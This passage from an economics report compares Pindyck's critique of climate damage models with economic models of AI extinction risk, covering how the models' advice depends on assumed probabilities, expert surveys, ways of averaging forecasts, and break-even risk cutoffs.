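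Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, points out that a modeller could just as well use T³ instead of T². The table compares the two curves using figures calculated for this report, with π₁ set to zero and π₂ chosen so that both give a loss of 1% at 2°C.

| Warming | Output lost, using T² | Output lost, using T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.2% | 3.3% |
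| 4°C | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 6°C | 8.3% | 21.4% |

The second curve's loss at 6°C is close to the 25% fall in American output during the Great Depression, and the first curve's is less than half as large. No modern economy has experienced 6°C of warming, so there is no evidence for choosing between the curves. Both may also have the wrong form, since they assume that warming lowers the level of output but doesn't slow its growth. If growth were slower by 0.1 percentage points a year, output would be almost 10% lower after a century, a much larger loss than a permanent 2% drop. Pindyck cites data from 136 countries in which higher temperatures reduced growth.

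The lack of evidence about extreme warming matters because, in Pindyck's view, the case for drastic cuts in emissions rests on the chance of a catastrophe. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely damage is too small and too distant to justify such cuts. He argues that modellers fit their damage functions to mild warming, so their results for 5°C or more are meaningless. This is slightly too strong, because some models do allow for very large changes. Pindyck (2018) mentions these models in a footnote in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, adding that critics consider their probabilities poorly specified.

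### Why simulation does not help

Modellers often replace an uncertain input with a probability distribution. A computer draws a value from it at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller then averages the results. The working group's 150,000 runs are an example of this method, called Monte Carlo simulation.

Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 60% chance of 2°C of warming, a 30% chance of 4°C and a 10% chance of 6°C. With the two curves in the table, the expected loss of output is 2.6% using T² and 5.0% using T³. Running the simulation a million times would make each figure more precise but would give no reason to prefer one over the other. The modeller could give each curve a probability of one half and report 3.8%, but that probability would be another guess.

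Pindyck makes the same complaint about the distributions themselves. In earlier work, he adjusted three plausible distributions for future warming to have the same mean and variance, and found that they still implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid it. In a later version of his conclusion, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he recommends changing a few important inputs and reporting how the answer changes. Readers can then see which assumption is responsible, which they can't see from an average over thousands of runs.

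Pindyck worries that people trust complicated models more than they should. His example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s book whose computer models helped persuade many people that the world would soon run out of resources. The models left out how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource and look for substitutes. He does not put climate models in the same category, since their builders try to use sound science and economics, but he thinks the builders have oversold them.

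### Asking experts about the worst outcomes

Pindyck instead proposes asking experts directly about catastrophes. They would agree on a few possible losses of output, such as 10%, 30% and 50%, and give each a plausible probability, meaning one that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept. An economist would then calculate the value of avoiding those losses and divide it by the number of tons of carbon dioxide emissions the world would have to cut to avoid them.

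Pindyck compares this with how analysts assessed the danger of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They had no data or model that could give a reliable probability, so they considered how events might plausibly unfold. He thinks the results were still useful for judging arms control agreements. AI extinction is more like a full nuclear war than like ordinary climate damage, because neither has ever happened and the likelihood of both depends on what people do.

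Pindyck works through an example with the answers of an imaginary expert.

| Output lost in 50 years | none | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The expected loss is about 5%. The two worst outcomes have a combined probability of only 9% but account for about 60% of that loss. If the world could rule them out by making emissions shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, Pindyck estimates that the benefit would be $89 trillion at a discount rate of 4%. The reduction would total 1.1 trillion tons, which gives a social cost of carbon of $81 a ton. The 4% chance of losing half of all output is still a guess, but anyone who thinks it is 2% can redo the calculation, get about $53, and see how much the result depends on it.

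The discount rate matters less in this method because Pindyck discounts the future cuts in emissions as well as the future damage. In his example, raising the rate from 2.5% to 6% lowers the estimate from $121 to $65. In the working group's results, lowering the rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplied the estimate by more than five.

Pindyck tried the method on experts in 2016. He emailed 6,833 researchers who had published heavily cited work on climate change. About 1,000 replied, and 534 answers remained after he removed unusable ones and outliers. Respondents gave the probabilities that climate change would reduce world output in fifty years' time by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% if governments did nothing more. They also said how fast emissions would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20% or more.

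Pindyck fitted three probability curves to the answers, so each group in the table has a range of estimates. Confident respondents are those who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5.

| Whose answers | Number | Social cost of carbon, per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 534 | $209–$295 |
| Everyone, more outliers removed | 409 | $147–$243 |
| Confident respondents | 230 | $108–$138 |
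| Confident respondents, more outliers removed | 212 | $67–$86 |

The official estimate at the time was about $40. When Pindyck calculated a separate figure for each person, the average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. He used the same 3% discount rate for all of them, so the figures differed mostly because people disagreed about how likely large losses were. The curves fitted to everyone's answers implied about a 26% chance of losing at least a fifth of world output.

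As with the AI surveys, few people replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Pindyck also points out that errors in small probabilities can push an average upwards. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a respondent can overestimate it by ten percentage points but underestimate it by one at most. The same could happen with estimates of AI extinction, which is a reason to distrust the mean answers in particular.

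The survey also gave Pindyck some of the freedom he had criticised modellers for having. His choice of whose answers to count could move the estimate from $67 to $295, and confident respondents may not know more than the others. He declined to name a correct figure, and said that the choice between about $80 and $200 depends on one's view of expertise. He was more confident that the official $40 was too low, since every group's estimate in the table was well above it.

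### The modellers' replies

Nordhaus had admitted some of the problems before Pindyck wrote. In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (2011), he listed the discount rate and uncertainty among the major open questions. He later raised the damages in his DICE model by 25%, a figure based on judgement, to allow for omitted harms such as lost species and catastrophes. In NBER's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus argues that different models suit different questions. Small models can compare all the costs and benefits but have little regional detail, while large models have that detail but are less transparent and make a full analysis of uncertainty impossible.

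John Weyant, a Stanford researcher who has long worked with these models, thinks Pindyck blames them for gaps in the underlying science. In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), he attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete understanding of the climate and the economy. Abandoning the models would not remove that uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the modellers, but it does not answer Pindyck's complaint that their results look more precise than anyone's knowledge allows.

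Metcalf and Stock defend the models on the grounds that governments need them. US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and leaving out the benefit of lower emissions has the same effect as setting it at zero. In 2006 the agency that sets American fuel economy standards left it out, saying that published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". In 2014 a judge ruled similarly against officials who had calculated the climate cost of expanding a Colorado coal mine and then removed it from their final analysis.

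These rulings count against ignoring a number because it is uncertain. A regulator who leaves extinction out of a cost-benefit analysis of AI is also treating its probability as zero, and zero has no better basis than 1%. But the court had a range of values from published research on climate damage. A judge in a case about AI would have little except experts' opinions, and would have to decide whether those count as evidence.

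Metcalf and Stock also doubt that a panel of experts would do better. They expect governments to choose panel members to represent a spectrum of views, regardless of scientific merit, and ask how anyone could check or repeat the panel's reasoning. Pindyck says that experts may base their opinions on integrated assessment models if they wish, but Metcalf and Stock assume that he would forbid it and so exclude many people who know the subject. As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggest that economists keep the models and use experts' answers to set the doubtful inputs.

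Some opponents of climate policy treated Pindyck's critique as a reason to do nothing. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, a response on the website of the think tank Resources for the Future, says they misinterpreted him. Pindyck compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, and was willing to start with a carbon tax at the working group's estimate of $21 or $33 and adjust it as people learned more.

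### What happened to the carbon price

Metcalf and Stock predicted that research would improve the damage functions. Economists had begun to study how output responds to unusually hot years, and to add up particular kinds of damage. One project estimated what rising seas would cost the American east coast by combining an insurance company's property values with elevation maps and the paths of real and simulated hurricanes. Pindyck welcomed such work but noted that it covers small changes over short periods, so it cannot show what fifty years at 5°C would do.

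In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the newer research to replace the three old models. It based its damage estimates partly on studies of deaths, crops, energy use and sea level, and arrived at a central figure of $190 for a ton emitted in 2020. Part of the increase came from a lower discount rate of about 2%. With a 2.5% rate, the EPA's figure was $120 and the older models' figure was $76, so the new evidence and methods also made a large difference. In 2021 the IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The EPA's estimate still left out many of the possible catastrophes that Pindyck considered most important.

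In an executive order in January 2025, President Donald Trump disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates and declared that the social cost of carbon had a poor basis in empirical science. In May the White House told agencies to leave the cost of greenhouse gases out of their analyses unless a law required it. The court had rejected a similar position in 2008. Pindyck had also said that the estimates lacked an empirical basis, but he wanted a simpler estimate and a carbon tax.

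### How far the critique applies to AI

The modeller chooses the extinction probability in Jones's models, like π₁ and π₂ in the damage function, without a theory or past cases to base it on. The two kinds of model are otherwise very different.

| | Climate models | Jones's models of AI |
|---|---|---|
| From cause to danger | Physics and a long temperature record connect emissions to warming | No accepted theory or record connects better AI to loss of control |
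| From danger to loss | Mostly guesswork, with some data for mild warming | Extinction ends all welfare, by assumption |
| Catastrophe | Largely left out | The main subject |
| Where the guesses are | Spread across many equations | Mostly in one visible number |

Pindyck's complaint that climate models neglect catastrophe does not apply to economic models of AI risk, because Jones starts from that outcome. His complaint about missing evidence applies more strongly. A climate modeller can use well-tested science to get from emissions to temperature, and mainly has to guess how much damage the warming will do. Jones has no such science, so he has to assume the entire extinction probability.

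The charge of false precision is stronger against some models than others. Jones's first paper uses only a few equations, and Jones admits that its yearly risks are made up, so a reader is unlikely to mistake them for measurements. The Monte Carlo simulation of safety spending in Jones (2025) is harder to defend. It draws the extinction risk and other inputs at random, and Pindyck's objection applies because the distribution for the risk is as much a guess as a single number would be.

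Jones's benchmark of a 1% risk over two decades, however, comes close to Pindyck's own method. Jones takes a probability supported by an expert survey and puts it into a short calculation that readers can repeat. Pindyck's method also requires an estimate of what it would take to prevent the catastrophe. His climate experts largely agreed that emissions would have to fall by about 2% a year. The equivalent for AI is how much a given amount of safety work would reduce the probability of extinction, which the AI surveys described earlier did not cover. A model of safety spending therefore needs a guess about this effect as well as about the probability itself, and the guess about the effect may be just as important.

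Pindyck has also used assumed probabilities in his own models of catastrophe. In a 2015 article with Ian Martin of the London School of Economics, he considered a society that faces several possible disasters, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. In their model, each disaster arrives at random at an average yearly rate and destroys part of consumption. They show that a society should not necessarily prevent every disaster for which the benefit of prevention exceeds the cost. If preventing each of three disasters would take a third of all consumption, people might pay to prevent any one of them, but preventing all three would leave them nothing to live on. In a later article they added disasters that kill people, and used the value of a statistical life to convert the deaths into lost consumption, much as Jones does. The yearly rates for events such as nuclear terrorism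 are rough guesses, like Jones's yearly extinction rate.

Pindyck's work therefore supports asking economists to keep their calculations simple and their guesses easy to see, but not asking them to stop putting probabilities on catastrophes. Such calculations would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because people could check the arithmetic but would still have no way to check the probability.

AI forecasts may also fail Pindyck's requirement that a range of experts accept the probabilities as plausible, since the two groups in the 2022 tournament never converged. Pindyck's climate experts also disagreed widely, but every group's estimate implied a carbon price above the official one. The spread of AI estimates would matter less if they also implied the same policy. Whether they do depends on how much a model's result changes with the extinction probability.

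## Does the model's answer only repeat the assumed probability?

The objection's fourth premise is that a model's advice changes greatly within the range of probabilities consistent with the evidence. In his first model, Jones calculates how long the planner should run the AI by comparing the benefit of running it for another year with the risk.

Another year raises consumption for good by g, which is 10%. It also carries a probability δ of losing everyone's life, and a year of life is worth v years of consumption. The same stretch of future is at stake on both sides, so its length cancels out. The planner therefore keeps the AI running while g is larger than δ × v, and stops once v has risen to g/δ. Under log utility, v is 6 today and 6 + gT after T years of growth. Setting this equal to g/δ gives

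T = 1/δ − 6/g,

which is 1/δ − 60 years at 10% growth. Jones reports results for yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and his equations also give the other rows of the table.

| Yearly extinction risk | Running time, γ = 1 | Total risk accepted, γ = 1 | Running time, γ = 2 | Running time, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years | 61% | 27 years | 14 years |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5.7 years |
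| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 9.5% | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 2% | none | none | none | none |

Under log utility the fourth premise is clearly true. A planner who raises her estimate of the extinction risk from 0.5% a year to 1.5% cuts the time she runs the AI from 140 years to less than seven. A planner who learns that the risk is 0.5% a year instead of 1% runs the AI for so much longer that the total chance of extinction rises from a third to a half.

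The planner never switches the AI on if the yearly risk is 1.67% or more. This limit is the same for every γ, because Jones values a year of life at six years of today's consumption in every version. The planner's decision is therefore the same whether someone puts the yearly risk at 3% or 30%. But the limit depends on the value of life. With the consumption figure from Jones's later paper, a year of life is worth about four and a half years of consumption, and the limit rises to 2.2%. Under log utility, a planner facing a yearly risk of 2% would then run the AI for about five years instead of not at all.

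When γ is 2, the advice changes much more slowly at low risks. Halving a small risk roughly doubles the consumption at which the planner stops, which adds only about seven years at 10% growth. The 2022 tournament's medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, or about 0.04% and 0.005% a year. If those were the risks of running the AI, the planner would run it for 36 years on the experts' figure and 57 years on the superforecasters'. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, but they lead to the same policy for the first 36 years. Under log utility, both lead to running times of thousands of years, which are too long to be practical advice.

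### How much to spend on safety

Jones begins the March 2025 draft of his paper on safety spending with a rough calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next ten or twenty years, that might justify spending 5% to 10% of income every year, though this doesn't account for whether the spending would reduce the risk. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

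In the full model, the planner divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then the gamble takes place. The extinction risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the one-time extinction risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The planner spends until the welfare lost by giving up another dollar of consumption equals the value of the lives that dollar would save. That happens at 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results when Jones changes one input at a time.

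| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money could remove four fifths of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
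| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The planner also values one future generation | 29.5% |

When the assumed risk, δ₀, quadruples from 0.5% to 2%, the budget less than triples. Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. Several other inputs matter about as much as δ₀, including φ and α, which are also guesses.

At very low risks the planner spends nothing. Jones gives 0.1% as an example, and with his baseline values spending begins at about 0.24%. The tournament's medians fall on either side of that threshold. The AI experts' 3% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, which would justify no spending. So the fourth premise can hold for safety spending too, even on the question of whether to spend at all.

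But that zero depends on the shape of Jones's curve. He assumes that the first million dollars of safety work does only slightly more good than the next million. If a few cheap projects could remove much of the danger, some spending would be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower. The forecasters may also have assumed that people would do some safety work, in which case their figures are too low to use as δ₀.

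### Drawing the risk at random

Jones accepts that nobody knows these inputs, so he draws random values for five of them in each of ten million simulations. When he draws the one-time extinction risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the average best budget is 8.1% of GDP. The best budget is zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds. When he draws the risk from 0% to 10% instead, the average rises to 20.7%, and the best budget is zero in only 13% of the runs.

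The results partly support Jones's view that his conclusion is robust, since optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP in most runs in both sets. But raising the upper limit of the assumed range from 2% to 10% multiplies the average budget by two and a half, so Pindyck's complaint about simulations applies here.

The shape of the distribution also matters. An even draw from 0% to 2% makes a risk above 1% as likely as a risk below it. Someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude might prefer to give each power of ten the same chance. If she does this between 0.01% and 2%, her mean risk is about 0.4% instead of 1%. With Jones's other baseline values, she should then spend about 5% of GDP, which is a third of what she should spend if her mean risk were 1%. No evidence favours one of these distributions over the other.

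The averages of 8.1% and 20.7% come from runs in which the planner knows the risk that the computer has drawn and picks the best budget for it. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing the risk, so these averages are also not quite the figures it needs. If δ₀ is the only unknown, the best budget depends on its mean, which gives 15.8% of GDP for the narrower range (mean 1%) and about 33% for the wider one (mean 5%).

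### Two models with the same risk

Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 revision of their paper, divide the extinction risk into four probabilities. The first is that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within some period, and the second is that it then takes over the important decisions. The third is that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, the fourth is that they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. They call the resulting disaster "doom", which can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment:

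p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They found no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the totals well-known people have given. They describe these values as illustrations only. Three of their scenarios have similar totals. The last column of the table, calculated by multiplying probabilities, gives the chance that AI takes over and all goes well. This is the only case in which they expect explosive growth.

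| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

A planner deciding whether to take the gamble would care a great deal about the last column, so the probability of extinction alone is not enough to predict the model's recommendation.

Growiec and Prettner do not commit to any of these totals. They calculate the largest one-time risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept for the sake of growth. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after the AI takes over, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. If γ is 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

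At a γ of 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of 4.9%, thousands of times more than Growiec and Prettner's planner does. Most of the gap comes from the different values they place on being alive. Jones makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when people have only enough to subsist, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. At a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If it were worth six, their calculation would give a cutoff of about 16% instead of 0.28%. Economists who agreed that the one-time risk was 1% could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to accept it, depending on which model they used.

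Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk, using a γ of 1. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up 25%. At other growth and discount rates, this second figure is always more than 10%, and they conclude that even someone who shares Yann LeCun's low estimate should give up that much.

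This conclusion is too strong, because the calculation starts after AI has taken over. In their illustration of LeCun's view, the probability of a takeover is only 0.5% and the total risk is about 0.01%. By their formula, avoiding an immediate risk of 0.01% would be worth about 0.2% of consumption. That would still be far more than the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, according to an estimate they cite. But 0.2% is the value of removing the whole risk, and their model has no parameter like Jones's α to show how much of the risk a given budget would remove.

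### Which average to use

A planner with several estimates of the extinction probability could try to combine them. In the one-time adoption choice, only the mean of δ matters, not the spread around it, because expected welfare falls linearly as δ rises.

Suppose the planner trusts three forecasters equally, and they put the one-time risk at 0.01%, 1% and 20%. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of these estimates is 7.0%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.58%. Jones's cutoff is 4.9% when γ is 2, so the planner refuses the AI if they use the arithmetic mean and adopts it if they use the geometric mean.

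The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the most worried forecaster says 40% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean rises from 7.0% to 13.7%, while the geometric mean rises only from 0.58% to 0.74%. If the least worried forecaster says 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at 7.0%, but the geometric mean falls from 0.58% to 0.13%.

The health economist Bates argued for the lower kind of average, the geometric mean, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's, on the assumption that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers, 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were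 below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%.

The results bunch at the low end because a single low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers can't offset it because no answer can exceed 100%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% would not change that. But this bunching does not lower the arithmetic mean. When the draws for each step are independent, the mean of the products should be close to the product of the means, which was 18.7%. Critics put the simulation's arithmetic mean at 9.7%, which is lower but still six times the headline figure.

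The critics mainly argued that a planner has to act on the arithmetic mean. If a fair coin decides whether a world's risk of catastrophe is 1% or 49%, about 250 out of a thousand such worlds would suffer a catastrophe, which matches the arithmetic mean of 25%. The geometric mean is 7%. Bates used a variant that averages the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 9%. A government that planned for 9% would face catastrophes far more often than it expected.

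Defenders of the geometric mean reply that forecasters' opinions are not like worlds picked by a coin flip. They say the geometric mean of forecasters' odds has scored better than the arithmetic mean of their probabilities on questions with known answers. They also object that one extreme person can dominate an arithmetic mean. If one of ten experts is certain of extinction, the mean can't be below 10%, whatever the others believe. But their evidence comes from settled questions, few of which are about very unlikely events.

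Both sides can be right because they are solving different problems. If the planner thinks each of the three forecasters has a one-third chance of having the correct figure, the rules of probability lead to the arithmetic mean. If she thinks all three are making noisy guesses at the same figure, she might estimate it with a geometric mean, but she would still have to consider how wrong that estimate could be and take the arithmetic mean over the possibilities. Her choice depends on why the forecasters disagree, which the tournament's organisers could not establish even after months of discussion. This supports the fourth premise, since the advice can reverse without any of the forecasts changing.

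The essay acknowledges another weakness in Bates's simulation. The simulation draws an answer for each step separately, so it can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, but people who expect one step to go badly probably expect the same of the others. When Bates asked the respondents directly for the overall risk, their average was 23.2%, higher than the product of their average answers for the individual steps.

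Bates cared less about the headline figure than about the spread, and wanted funders to find out whether the world is dangerous or safe. The spread does matter if the planner can learn something before deciding. With the three estimates above, a planner who has to decide immediately would refuse the AI, and expected welfare would be 325 in the units of the earlier example. If she could first find out which forecaster was right, she would adopt the AI in two cases out of three, and expected welfare would rise to about 335.

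The spread of possible risks also matters in Jones's running-time model. Under log utility, a planner who is sure that the yearly risk is 1% runs the AI for 40 years. If she thinks 0.5% and 1.5% are equally likely, the mean is still 1%, but the best running time is about 56 years. Decades without a disaster make the lower risk more likely, so the later years of a long run look less dangerous than the early ones.

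### When the worst cases decide everything

In some models of catastrophe, assumptions about the most extreme outcomes can outweigh any amount of data. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the dismal theorem.

As a simplified example, let utility be −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level. This is the standard formula with a γ of 2 and no constant. Utility is −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fall to a tenth, a 0.1% chance of a fall to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of a fall to a thousandth, and so on without end. Each possibility contributes −0.1 to expected utility, so the total is minus infinity. If each probability were instead a hundredth of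 the one before, the contributions would be −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on, and the total would be only about −0.11.

There is no example of an economy losing 99.9% of its consumption that would help anyone choose between these two patterns. Weitzman showed that the first pattern can arise because people have to estimate how variable the climate is from a limited record, and their uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would imply. More observations reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. Unless the modeller limits the possible loss, the planner in Weitzman's model would give up almost all of today's consumption to secure a little more in the future. With a limit, the answer depends heavily on where the modeller sets it.

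Replying in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution is important but argued that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The value of a little extra consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probabilities of extreme losses have to shrink slowly enough that this growth outweighs the decline in probability. If either condition fails, expected losses can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

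Jones's adoption model avoids the problem because the loss from extinction is fixed. Utility is zero for the dead and, with γ above 1, never exceeds ū for the living. In the earlier example, the planner loses all future welfare in an extinction, which is about 342 if the AI would otherwise have succeeded. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the expected loss is at most 342. Jones's utility formula for the living would fall to minus infinity as consumption approached zero, but people in his model either get richer or die, so this never happens. A model that included fates worse than death would need to limit how bad they could be.

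The other requirement is that the planner discounts the future. Jones finds that as the effective discount rate approaches zero, the planner accepts no extinction risk for growth alone, because an endless future is at stake. The opposite happens when the benefits are infinite. With γ at 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner's planner places infinite value on growth of 10% or more, so any chance of survival justifies the gamble. In both cases the extinction probability no longer affects the advice. The fourth premise is false there, but only because the modeller determined the advice by choosing the discount rate and γ.

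### What the calculation adds

With γ above 1 and ordinary discounting, it is fair to say that the levels the models recommend repeat their assumptions. Jones's budget of 15.8% of GDP depends on an assumed 1% risk. The figure means little to a reader who doesn't know this, and a reader who thinks 0.1% is just as plausible has no reason to accept it.

The model assumes the risk but calculates how the advice depends on it, so its answer does more than repeat the assumed probability. Suppose three people agree that the yearly risk is exactly 1%, and all have a γ of 2. One consumes as much as the average American, one half as much and one twice as much. According to Jones's equations, the average person would run the AI for four and a half years, the poorer one for more than eleven, and the richer one would never switch it on. Their choices differ because extra consumption is worth more to the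 poor, and knowing their risk estimates would not be enough to predict the difference.

The relation can also be used to find beliefs that don't fit together. Someone may accept a one-time risk of 1% and still oppose any spending on safety. In Jones's spending model, that position requires a further belief, for example that money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. She may have good reasons for that belief, but she now has to defend a claim about safety research, which critics can dispute without knowing the probability of extinction.

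## Solving for the probability instead of assuming it

The one-time adoption model does not need an extinction probability as an input. Jones instead solves for the risk at which its planner is indifferent, which he says "sidesteps the need to calibrate this parameter". This contradicts the objection's first premise, that a model weighing the benefits of AI against extinction needs such a probability.

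### Calculating the cutoff

If W₀ is welfare without the AI and W₁ is welfare with it, the planner is indifferent when (1 − δ) × W₁ equals W₀. The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

In the earlier example, with γ at 2, welfare was 325 without the AI and about 342 with it. Those figures are the discounted sum of the utility of each year of life, 7 − 1/c, where consumption c starts at 1 and grows at rate g. The planner discounts by 2% a year, half of it for ordinary mortality, so a constant 7 a year is worth 7/0.02, or 350. The 1/c term shrinks at rate g as people get richer and by another 2% a year from discounting, so it adds up to 1/(0.02 + g). Welfare is therefore 350 − 1/(0.02 + g).

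- Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and welfare is 350 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With the AI, consumption grows by 10% a year and welfare is 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Faster growth cannot raise this cutoff much. If the AI made consumption infinite overnight, the 1/c term would fall to zero, welfare would be 350 and the cutoff would be 7.1%. Someone with a γ of 2 who puts the risk at 10% therefore doesn't need to forecast growth to turn down an AI that only makes people richer.

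Longer lives make far more difference to the cutoff. If the AI also halves mortality to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the discount rate falls to 1.5%. Welfare with the AI rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. The table gives his cutoffs for other cases.

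| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The cutoff depends on the other inputs. If a year of life is worth four and a half years of consumption rather than six, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to about 6%. If instead the AI raises growth only to 5% a year, the cutoff falls to 3.2%. But none of these calculations uses an estimate of how dangerous AI is, so the first premise is false. A defender of the objection can replace it with a weaker premise, that nobody can turn the cutoff into advice without judging whether the real risk is above or below it.

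### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Economists and lawyers had worked backwards to a probability before. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner applied what he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis" to disasters that could end civilisation. He divided the government's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, Posner concludes that the government should spend more.

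*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, goes through several of the calculations. The bioterrorism figures in the table come from a talk by Posner that *Reason* magazine reported.

| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid, kills everyone | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million |
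| 2 km asteroid, kills 1.5 billion | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Engineered plague, kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | "much higher", with no figure |

The case is clearest for the smaller asteroid, whose estimated probability is 3,000 times the implied one. The estimate could be a hundred times too high and the government would still be spending too little by this test. For the plague, Posner had no estimate to compare with 1 in 500,000 and, according to Reason, simply asserted that the true figure was higher. The same division gives the implied probability in both cases, but only the asteroid has a record of past impacts to support an estimate.

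(The two asteroid losses look odd because Posner values a life at $50,000 for the larger asteroid, whose yearly probability is below one in a million, and at $2 million for the smaller one. The death of everyone therefore costs less than the death of 1.5 billion people. Parson finds none of the reasons for this persuasive. For the plague, Posner used $7 million a life and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering.)

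Posner's closest precedent for AI is a particle accelerator. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new collider in 2000, some people feared that it might create a particle that would turn all the matter it touched into more of the same, destroying the Earth. As with Jones's planner, the choice was between a benefit and a small chance of losing everything. By Posner's figures, the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million if the danger was ignored. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would have added an expected cost of about $500 million over the collider's lifetime, so the break-even risk was about 1 in 12 million a year.

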